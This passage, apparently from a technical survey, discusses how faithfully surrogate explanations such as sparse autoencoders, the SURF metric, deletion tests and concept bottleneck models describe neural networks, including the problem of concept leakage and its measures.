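SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part nearly vanishes, and the second shrinks by the factor $1 - w_1$. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1, about 890 times the share they missed overall. Delisle and Tan propose training the SAE with PC1 removed and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested.

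Even the corrected figure measures only how closely the activations match. Kumar and Ahuja note that reconstruction error does not map clearly onto output error, so researchers also run the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations and compare the output with the original model's.

### Agreement between outputs

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models have the same most probable output. KL divergence compares the whole distribution. If the original assigns probability $P(y)$ to output $y$ and the rebuilt model assigns $Q(y)$, then

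$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose the original model assigns probability 0.9 to "goldfinch" and 0.1 to "siskin", while the rebuilt model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The models agree on the top answer, but the KL divergence is 0.23; it would be 0 if the distributions were identical. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which trains SAEs on a transformer that models disease histories, reports both top-answer agreement and KL divergence, and treats KL divergence as the main measure.

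Many SAE papers report the change in cross-entropy, the model's prediction loss, instead of KL divergence. This is a looser test because it depends only on the probability of the correct token, and improvements on some tokens can cancel out worse predictions on others. The change can therefore be zero even when the two models' predictions are quite different.

Kumar and Ahuja accept both quantities for ranking SAEs, but object that neither shows how faithful an SAE is in absolute terms. A good score is also weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them.

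### Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF)

For image classifiers, Kumar and Ahuja ask whether the explanation a user sees, a score and an importance for each concept, is enough to produce the model's outputs. Two earlier measures, from the concept-finding methods ICE and ConceptSHAP, don't test this. ICE's measure uses the concept scores to rebuild the embedding, the activation vector just before the final layer, and then applies the original model's final layer. ConceptSHAP's measure rebuilds the embedding with a trained two-layer network.

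In both cases the importances play no part, and a person looking at the explanation couldn't carry out the calculation. Both measures also ignore errors on most of the classes. SURF replaces the rebuilding step with a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, \mathcal{P}(h; V_i)_k,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(h; V_i)_k$ is the score of concept $k$ among the concepts $V_i$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. For the goldfinch head, the importances 2, 1.5 and −1 give the correct score of 2.9. If an explanation listed all three importances as 1, the sum would be 1.8, an error of 1.1. ICE's measure would be unchanged.

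SURF reports two errors between the original and rebuilt models. One is the average absolute difference between their class scores. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both because probabilities emphasise the top class, while class scores have no common scale across models.

To compare the measures, they made explanations that they already knew how to rank by quality. The explanations were for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The best explanation used the final layer's own weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally did the same to the concept directions. The table gives the probability error, with top-1 agreement in brackets.

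| Measure | Model's own weights | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

ICE's measure fails to detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP's measure gives its best score to the entirely random explanation, apparently because its network has a million trained parameters and can recover the classes from random directions. The table shows the version trained with cross-entropy; a second version did badly throughout. The middle SURF result also shows that top-1 agreement is a weak measure, since the surrogate picked the same class as the model 97.5% of the time while getting most of the probability wrong.

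The check somewhat favors SURF, which has the same form as the linear layer it imitates. But that isn't why the other two fail on random importances. They fail because neither uses the importances.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The SAE had the lowest probability error, 0.195. HU-MCD and MCD, which represent a concept as a subspace instead of a single direction, had errors of 0.384 and 0.426. ICE had an error of 0.628, although its top-1 agreement was 98.9%. CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO had errors between 0.878 and 0.932. The SAE's error rose to 0.226 on an InceptionV3 and 0.567 on a VGG11. In a test on facial attributes, only three of six methods did clearly better than chance. In a test on estimating age from a photograph, the SAE surrogate's estimate differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average.

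Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They blame part of the error on concepts that a method learns from one class's images but must apply to images of every class. Their conclusion seems too strong for CRAFT, whose importances are Sobol indices, which are never negative and so can't be expected to work as coefficients in a sum. CRAFT's poor result shows that a reader can't add up its importances to get the output, but the network may still use its concepts.

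SURF covers only the final linear layer, and Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work. SURF also compares outputs on ordinary inputs, so a surrogate that relied on the belly would get a perfect score on the 100 bird photographs.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests remove the highest-ranked concepts and measure the change in the original model's output. They differ in where they delete the concepts. ACE paints the relevant part of the image grey, and MCD fills it in with plausible pixels. A test in CDISCO zeroes the weights associated with a concept, and CRAFT sets the concept score to zero and rebuilds the activation.

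Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these. They worry about unnatural activations, and they also cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on an undesirable feature by changing its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Replacing a feature with values drawn from realistic data would be more accurate, but it requires averaging over many dimensions, which takes a lot of computation.

Delisle and Tan found a case where deleting features gives misleading results. They ranked SAE features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Many of these top features rebuild PC1 together, and their components in other directions cancel out. Deleting one feature upsets that cancellation. Removing only the components outside PC1 reproduced 88–100%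 of the damage in the four models they checked. Deleting these features does raise the loss, but the rise reflects how the SAE divided up PC1 and is weak evidence of which features the network itself relies on.

Deletion is useful because it intervenes on the model, which is how it distinguishes the two bird classifiers. Without it, an analyst must assume that models with the same outputs respond to the same things. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eleven language models from four families, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The study recorded each model's log-odds for its answer, then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured the change. The models were trained separately and none was built to imitate another, but the question of whether one can explain another is the same.

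For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between the log-odds and 0.451 between the changes caused by deleting sentences. When the researchers deleted single words instead, the figures were 0.719 and 0.168. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but they predicted almost nothing about the effects of deletion.

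Some of the gap comes from pooling the questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will have correlated log-odds because both separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 for the log-odds and 0.428 for the changes. Among the "no" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. Separating the questions this way removes most of the sentence-level gap, and the gap reverses on questions that both models got right. This suggests that pooled output agreement largely measures whether two models know the same answers.

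An average also hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the other prompts, the figure was 47%.

Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can produce unnatural inputs, but the test needs such inputs, so this objection can't be decisive. If belly and crown always occur together, any input that separates them is unusual, and a measure restricted to normal inputs can't distinguish the two classifiers. Baseline Shapley also uses such inputs. It would return the same attributions for the original and rebuilt models if they agreed on every combination of features it evaluates, but measuring fidelity on whole photographs doesn't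 check for agreement on those combinations.

It is reasonable to run deletion tests with several replacement values, since a result that holds only when the replacement is zero deserves little trust. Where possible, the analyst should also find real inputs that have one feature without the other.

### Agreement on shifted data

Every fidelity score is measured on a particular set of inputs, and changing that set can change the explanation as well as the score. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted linear classifiers to a neural network's decisions in a region around one point. As they shrank the region, fidelity rose, but the coefficient of one feature also changed from positive to negative, so whether that feature appeared to count for or against the decision depended on the size of the region.

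The strictest methods require the surrogate to match the model at every point of a domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with fidelity on a finite set of points and notes that intermediate options exist. Testing on shifted data is one of them.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of why this matters. They trained two-layer Transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The trained models did this almost perfectly, even when the arrangement of brackets was unfamiliar, and were right about 75% of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

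Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the matching bracket. One method kept only the main dimensions of the vectors that determine where the layer attends. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements but diverged considerably on unfamiliar ones. It seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lose the finer detail that the original used to generalise.

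A second simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, erred in the other direction. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An analyst who studied only this simplified model would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

The pattern partly held for larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was widest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. There, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. All the models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

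Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied the same problem for SAEs and transcoders. They tested dictionaries on newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to induce hallucinations. They measured the change in cross-entropy and a deletion score, which is the normalised fall in the model's output score when the top 32 features are removed.

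The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. On the hallucination prompts, a GPT-2 transcoder matched the layer more closely after fine-tuning on the new data, with the change in cross-entropy falling from 0.047 to 0.011. But its top features accounted for less of the output, and the deletion score fell from 0.737 to 0.579. Rotating the dictionary to line up with the directions most active in the new data gave an even lower deletion score of 0.44. Lim and colleagues' full method, which also refits the decoder, improved both measures, reducing the change in cross-entropy to 0.0014 and raising the deletion score to 0.963.

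Reconstruction error needs no labels, so it remains useful as a warning. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to decide when to steer an image classifier with SAE features. Steering without this check substantially reduced accuracy on some shifted datasets, where the SAE reconstructed the activations poorly.

### Fidelity to the model and accuracy on the task

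A surrogate that matches the original closely may still miss what makes the original good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate $g$ to a network $f$ and measured the share of the network's variation that it captured:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

$\lambda$ was 0.92 for a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, an ordinary linear model trained on the data explained 78%, and the surrogate explained only 67%. The network's advantage over a linear model came from the 8% that the surrogate missed.

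In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on districts with middle incomes and tested on the extremes. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle-income and highest-income districts. But the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle-income districts and better in the highest-income ones, because the network had become less accurate there.

This is a good argument against treating a surrogate's coefficients as facts about insurance or housing, but a weaker one against using fidelity to measure match, since a surrogate meant to explain a network should reproduce its mistakes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in a third sense, to describe whether a concept layer trained on approximate concept labels is also optimal for the true ones.

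### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis had run many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The explanation is a surrogate $e$ that predicts the answers to questions about the network, and its error is

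$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(a(q), S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $a(q)$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's prediction, $D$ measures the difference, and $\mu$ is the chosen distribution of questions. Ordinary fidelity includes only questions of the form "what is the output on this input?" A deletion test adds "what would the output be without the crown feature?"

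An estimate needs a comparison with what chance would produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, such as the correlation between attributions and measured intervention effects, then with $B$ random copies the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

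Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, provided that the real network beats all of them.

In one experiment, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of the language model BERT. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but their accuracy was not significantly different at any layer from that of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A review's words carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. A probe's accuracy therefore can't show that the network computed the sentiment unless it exceeds what a probe achieves on a random network. Probes for part-of-speech labels did exceed this baseline in the middle layers.

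However, beating a random network doesn't show which of two learned mechanisms a model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a small network with two internal units, A and B, that each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Three explanations match the output on every input: the network uses A, it uses B, or it uses both. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the third, but the first two are equally simple.

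Interventions can distinguish these explanations. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network's output becomes 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A in the same way, so only the explanation with both units remains. The interventions to try are obvious here, but in large networks, redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and how to find the interventions that distinguish them is still an open problem.

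## Concept bottleneck models: when a concept score carries more than the concept

When a team deploys the concept bottleneck model itself, there is no separate original model for it to match, and a linear head makes the attributions exact. But the scores may not mean what their labels suggest. Training may have made the score labelled "yellow belly" depend on the species in ways unrelated to bellies, a problem researchers call leakage. An attribution can then correctly report how much the score contributed to the prediction while giving a wrong idea of how much the bird's belly colour mattered.

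### How training decides what a score contains

The three training modes differ in how much extra information can reach the head. Independent training trains the head only on true concept labels, so the head can't learn to use anything else in the scores. Sequential training trains it on the predicted scores, so it can use any extra information they contain. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective for joint training as $\lambda \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_y$, where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the error on the concept labels, $\mathcal{L}_y$ is the error on the task label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. The task error changes $g$ as well as $f$, so it pushes information useful for the task into the scores. Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for a set of knee x-rays and 0.01 for the CUB birds,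 choosing the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

The form of the score also affects how much it can carry beyond the concept. Scores can be hard (0 or 1) or soft (a probability), and some models pass the logit instead. A soft belly score can be 0.95 for one species and 0.65 for another, but a concept-accuracy test will count both as a correct "yes".

### A correct attribution that supports a false sentence

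Suppose a jointly trained model must tell goldfinches from siskins using two concepts, "yellow belly" and "black crown". In this example, both species have both features and differ only in their wing bars, which aren't one of the model's concepts. No head could separate the species using the true concept values, but the model can if the wing bars influence the belly score. Let the head be $F = 10c_1 + c_2 - 8.9$, where $c_1$ is the belly score, $c_2$ is the crown score, and a positive output means "goldfinch".

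| Bird | Belly score | Crown score | Output | Output with both scores corrected to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Siskin | 0.65 | 0.9 | −1.5 | 2.1 |

Concept accuracy and task accuracy are both 100%. With the average of the two birds as the baseline, SHAP gives the goldfinch's belly score 10 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 1.5 and its crown score 0. Those numbers are exactly right for the head. But both birds have yellow bellies, and the wing bars made the difference. A reader of the chart would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model chose goldfinch over siskin because of the yellow belly.

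Correcting a concept score by hand can turn a right prediction into a wrong one. If someone sees the siskin's yellow belly and sets the score to 1, the output rises to 2.0 and the model calls the bird a goldfinch.

Parisini and colleagues produced the same effect in models trained to compute "concept 1 or concept 2". With $\lambda = 1$, the soft scores for concept 1 already varied with concept 2 and with the answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, their distribution looked more like the answer's than concept 1's.

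### Where leakage comes from

Soft scores can carry a lot of information about an image even when the concepts are meaningless. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that used random concepts, each defined by a random plane through the data, to predict whether a digit was even. With enough of these concepts, most of the information in the images reached the head. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced the effect but did not remove it.

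If each score is a linear function of a $d$-dimensional embedding, then $d$ scores in random directions almost always determine the embedding, and a linear head can rebuild any linear classifier from them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a version of this result, showing that linearly separable classes stay separable with high probability when the number of random concepts is proportional to $d$. High task accuracy with a long concept list is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on what the concepts mean. As a remedy, the paper proposes a tree of small bottlenecks, which raises the number of random concepts needed in proportion to the number of branching points.

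An incomplete concept list tends to increase leakage, as the missing wing bars did above. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, which cut the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Soft models trained on the reduced lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A weak head has a similar effect. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. No linear head can compute this from zeros and ones. But $g$ receives the whole image, so it can output (0.95, 0.4) when only the first feature is present, (0.4, 0.95) when only the second is, (0.55, 0.55) when both are and (0.05, 0.05) when neither is. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the head only has to check whether the sum exceeds 1.2. When Parisini and colleagues gave linear heads nonlinear tasks, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. A linear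 head therefore keeps attributions exact but can make the scores harder to interpret.

In these experiments, raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but leakage levelled off before reaching zero, and at a higher level for logits than for probabilities. When $\lambda$ exceeded about 10, models often learned the task poorly or began to leak more.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I(a, b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Their concepts-task leakage score compares the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ with the true concept $c_i$:

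$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; u(\hat{c}_i) - u(c_i)\big), \qquad u(a) = \frac{I(a, y)}{H(y)}.$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the task label $y$, so $u(a)$ is the share of that uncertainty that $a$ removes. For the two birds, the true belly label is always 1, so it gives no information about the species, but the belly score identifies the species completely. The belly's CTL is therefore 1, the maximum, and the crown's is 0. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is a companion measure of whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

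Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal that concept scores carry extra information. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models that both had perfect concept and task accuracy. Correcting every concept by hand lowered task accuracy by 67 percentage points in the model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, but did not lower it in the model trained with $\lambda = 0.1$. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

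Correcting concept scores by hand can reveal leakage but can't rule it out. If true concept values make a standard bottleneck model worse, the head must depend on something else in the scores, but some leakage may still be present even if they make it better. When the scores are logits, the true values can't be substituted directly, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its observed values.

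*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a test for leakage that avoids estimating mutual information. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image, so task accuracy above chance must come from leakage. A label-free CBM, which scores concepts automatically instead of learning them from human annotations, showed strong leakage on this test.

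CTL has become a standard measure, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) adopts it. But it is computed for one score at a time, so it misses information that only a combination of scores reveals. It also can't detect when a model bypasses the scores. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based model had a CTL of 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM, because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. The estimate also depends on the method. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found on mainly synthetic data that the stability of their own information-based measure depended on the choice of classifier.

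### Why the bottleneck lets other information through

Leakage can occur even when training works as intended. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that the usual training objective rewards a score for encoding the concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. A score could in principle encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

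This was tested on image sets whose underlying properties are known. In one, MPI3D, the model had to name an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties of the scene. A standard CBM predicted every concept perfectly and the shape with 99.9% accuracy. Two variants that restrict what passes from the scores to the head reached only 24.2%. So about three-quarters of the standard model's accuracy depended on information outside the concepts, but SHAP would have attributed all of it to the named concepts.

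The scores also held information that was useless for the task, so pressure from the task can't be the only reason they carry more than the concepts. Knowing the scores removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, beyond what the concepts already explained. In a second image set, the scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about an irrelevant property.

As a remedy, Almudévar and colleagues propose a minimal CBM, which adds a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all the measured extra information on MPI3D, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. The effect was smaller on CUB, where the extra information fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, and concept accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%. They argue that the lost task accuracy isn't a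 defect, since the concepts never supported it.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

CUB is the standard benchmark for these models, and whether its 112 concepts are enough for the task depends on how they are labeled. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the list as complete because the concepts predict the species perfectly. That is true of the usual labels, which are identical for every bird of a species, so the 112 yes-or-no values together identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues, in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the annotations people made for each photograph. These agreed with the species-level labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The best classifier trained on the per-photograph annotations identified the species 37.5% of the time, compared with 70%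 or more for published models.

Only one crowdworker annotated each photograph, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% isn't a ceiling. An image model may also pick up legitimate detail that a yes-or-no label omits. But a model that reported only what each photograph showed would score about 82% against the species-level labels, so one that scores 95% must be inferring some concepts from the species.

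Saralajew and colleagues then tested how much of each model's accuracy they could recover from the concept scores, fitting one linear probe to the soft scores and another to the rounded ones. They tested a joint CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM represents each concept with vectors and gives the head those vectors instead of the single score that users see.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores |
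|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, labels per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, labels per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-photograph labels, the visible scores leave 15 points of the CEM's accuracy unexplained, so a chart of those scores omits part of what the head uses. With species-level labels, rounding the scores makes almost no difference, because the rounded pattern still identifies the species. Hard scores, a common defence against leakage, would therefore offer little protection here.

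To find where the species information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each feature could depend on. They trained the model only on concept labels and fitted the probe afterwards.

| Part of the image available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
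| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The step to 33-pixel patches is the most informative because it lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Smaller patches can't fit many shapes and patterns, so the later drops partly reflect worse concept detection. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

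Even the 33-pixel model often responded most strongly in the wrong place. With species-level labels, its strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It tended to score bellies, wings and tails from the head, which is distinctive for each species. Training on per-photograph labels changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. On such a model, a large bar for "yellow belly" may reflect a goldfinch's head.

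Blurring the relevant body part was a more direct test. In the CEM, this lowered the concept score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered it by about half as much. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the prediction could change while the concept scores used in a concept chart stayed almost the same.

The experiments cover one dataset, and changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so the percentages aren't an exact breakdown of the causes. Saralajew and colleagues also did not test corrections by hand.

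### A loss that penalises leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the leakage measure into training. Their model takes an image and a text together, and its loss includes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}} = \big(\hat{u}(\hat{c}_i) - \hat{u}(c_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{u}$ is an estimate of the share $u$ in the CTL formula. The estimate comes from smooth density curves, which makes the loss differentiable. Squaring the difference penalises a score for carrying less task information than the true concept, as well as for carrying more.

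On news articles from four sections, with 195 concepts, the loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, averaged over two kinds of head. Accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. For example, early in training the score for the concept "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be, but it also separated food, music and technology articles from one another. By late in training, the score distributions for those three sections had nearly merged.

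Moreau and colleagues also replaced the linear head with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which applies a learned curve to each concept and sums the results. This cut CTL by 30% on average with almost no change in accuracy, which supports the idea that weak heads encourage leakage. The new head is still easy to explain because it is additive, so Baseline Shapley and occlusion both return the exact change in each concept's curve.

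The results on birds are less clear. On 15 CUB species, the full method reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for independent training, and leaked slightly less (0.026 against 0.032). With a larger underlying network, it was again more accurate but leaked more than independent training (0.045 against 0.025). Another weakness is that the concept labels are similarity scores from other neural networks, and the loss removes only information beyond what those scores contain. If the reference score for "athletic performance" already distinguishes food from music, training will preserve the distinction.

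### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing leakage makes these models impractical, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal features, a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper recommends allowing the extra information and controlling where it goes.

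Leakage is "benign" in this account if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the representation keeps all the task information in the input that the concepts lack. Localisation means that what a concept contributes stays in the component that a user changes when correcting it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task error after every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)), y\big)\big].$$

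The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent CBM reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid CBM, which gives the head 500 extra unnamed activations, reached 73.3% when trained with this loss, with nearly the same concept quality. Its accuracy also rose as users corrected more concepts. Leakage therefore doesn't always prevent useful corrections, although several leaky models barely responded to them when trained without the loss.

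Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the heads' weights. On average, 4.31 of a species' five largest weights in the hybrid model were for the same concepts as in the independent model. Two independent models with different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the loss shared 2.01. It is therefore fair to ask why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the independent model does.

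The comparison shows that the two heads rank the named concepts similarly, but those concepts may not explain most of the hybrid's output, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Much of the 26-point advantage in accuracy presumably comes through the unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial and argues that they are still useful, which is true as long as the reader can see how large the missing part is.

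### Corrections that stop halfway

Users rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't make corrections safe. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can raise the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. The head may have learned to use a mistaken concept score together with the unnamed activations. Correcting only the score then gives the head a combination that it handles badly.

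Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 reduced the average error, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state that was worse than no correction. Adding a second loss, which penalises any single correction that increases the error, reduced this figure to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The percentages exaggerate the practical damage, because any increase counts, however small. The average worst increase in loss was 0.0054 with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ alone and 0.0004 with both losses.

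Marcou and colleagues instead let the unnamed variables change along with the concept. Their model learns how the two vary together, so correcting the belly score also shifts any unnamed variable that correlates with it. The effect of a correction then differs from the belly's bar in a SHAP chart of the head, because the bar doesn't include the resulting changes in the other inputs.

### Reading a SHAP chart of concepts

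The critics' findings imply that a bar labelled "yellow belly" should be labelled "yellow-belly score". The analyst needs evidence about what changes the score before saying anything about bellies. An easy first check is to round the scores and recompute the chart. In the goldfinch and siskin example, rounding gives both birds the values (1, 1), and the belly's attribution falls from 1.5 to 0. On CUB with species-level labels, a model that leaks badly could pass this check, so the analyst should also blur the belly in the photograph and see whether the score falls.

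On the defenders' view, an incomplete chart can still be useful, but it needs a bar for everything without a name. With a linear head, this bar is easy to compute by adding up the attributions of the 500 unnamed activations. If the named concepts contribute 1.1 to a goldfinch score and the unnamed activations contribute 1.8, the reader can see that the named concepts explain less than half of the score. An ordinary soft CBM can't provide this bar because any leaked information is already inside the named scores. A hybrid model can therefore give a more accurate chart, but only if training has kept leaked information out of the named scores, which a separate channel does not guarantee.

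Readers cannot tell from either kind of chart whether a correction will help. A bar of +1.5 compares the current score with a baseline, but a correction replaces the current score with the true value, which can lead to the wrong species, as in the siskin example.

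## Concept layers added to a frozen model

The bottleneck models trained on CUB need concept labels for every training photograph, and few datasets have them. A post-hoc CBM avoids this requirement by starting from an already trained network. This means there is again an original model, which an attribution over the new concepts may or may not describe accurately.

### What happens to the original head

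Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze the backbone, which is every layer up to the last hidden one. It turns an image into an activation vector $a$ of $d$ numbers. They choose a direction $v_i$ in that space for each concept and compute the concept's score by projection:

$$c_i = \frac{\langle a, v_i\rangle}{\|v_i\|^2}.$$

They then train a new sparse linear head to predict the class from the scores. The original head plays no part.

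The new head learns from the true labels, so training doesn't reward it for copying the original's mistakes. On CUB, the original was right 61.2% of the time and the post-hoc CBM 58.8%. With those accuracies, the two models could agree on anywhere from 20% to 97.6% of the photographs. The shared backbone makes the low end unlikely, but only a fidelity measure such as SURF would show how closely the models agree. An analyst who wants the head to imitate the original can train it on the original's predictions instead.

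For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes) and two other datasets, the "original model" is a linear classifier that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on the same activations. These comparisons had no original head to drop.

### Where the concepts come from

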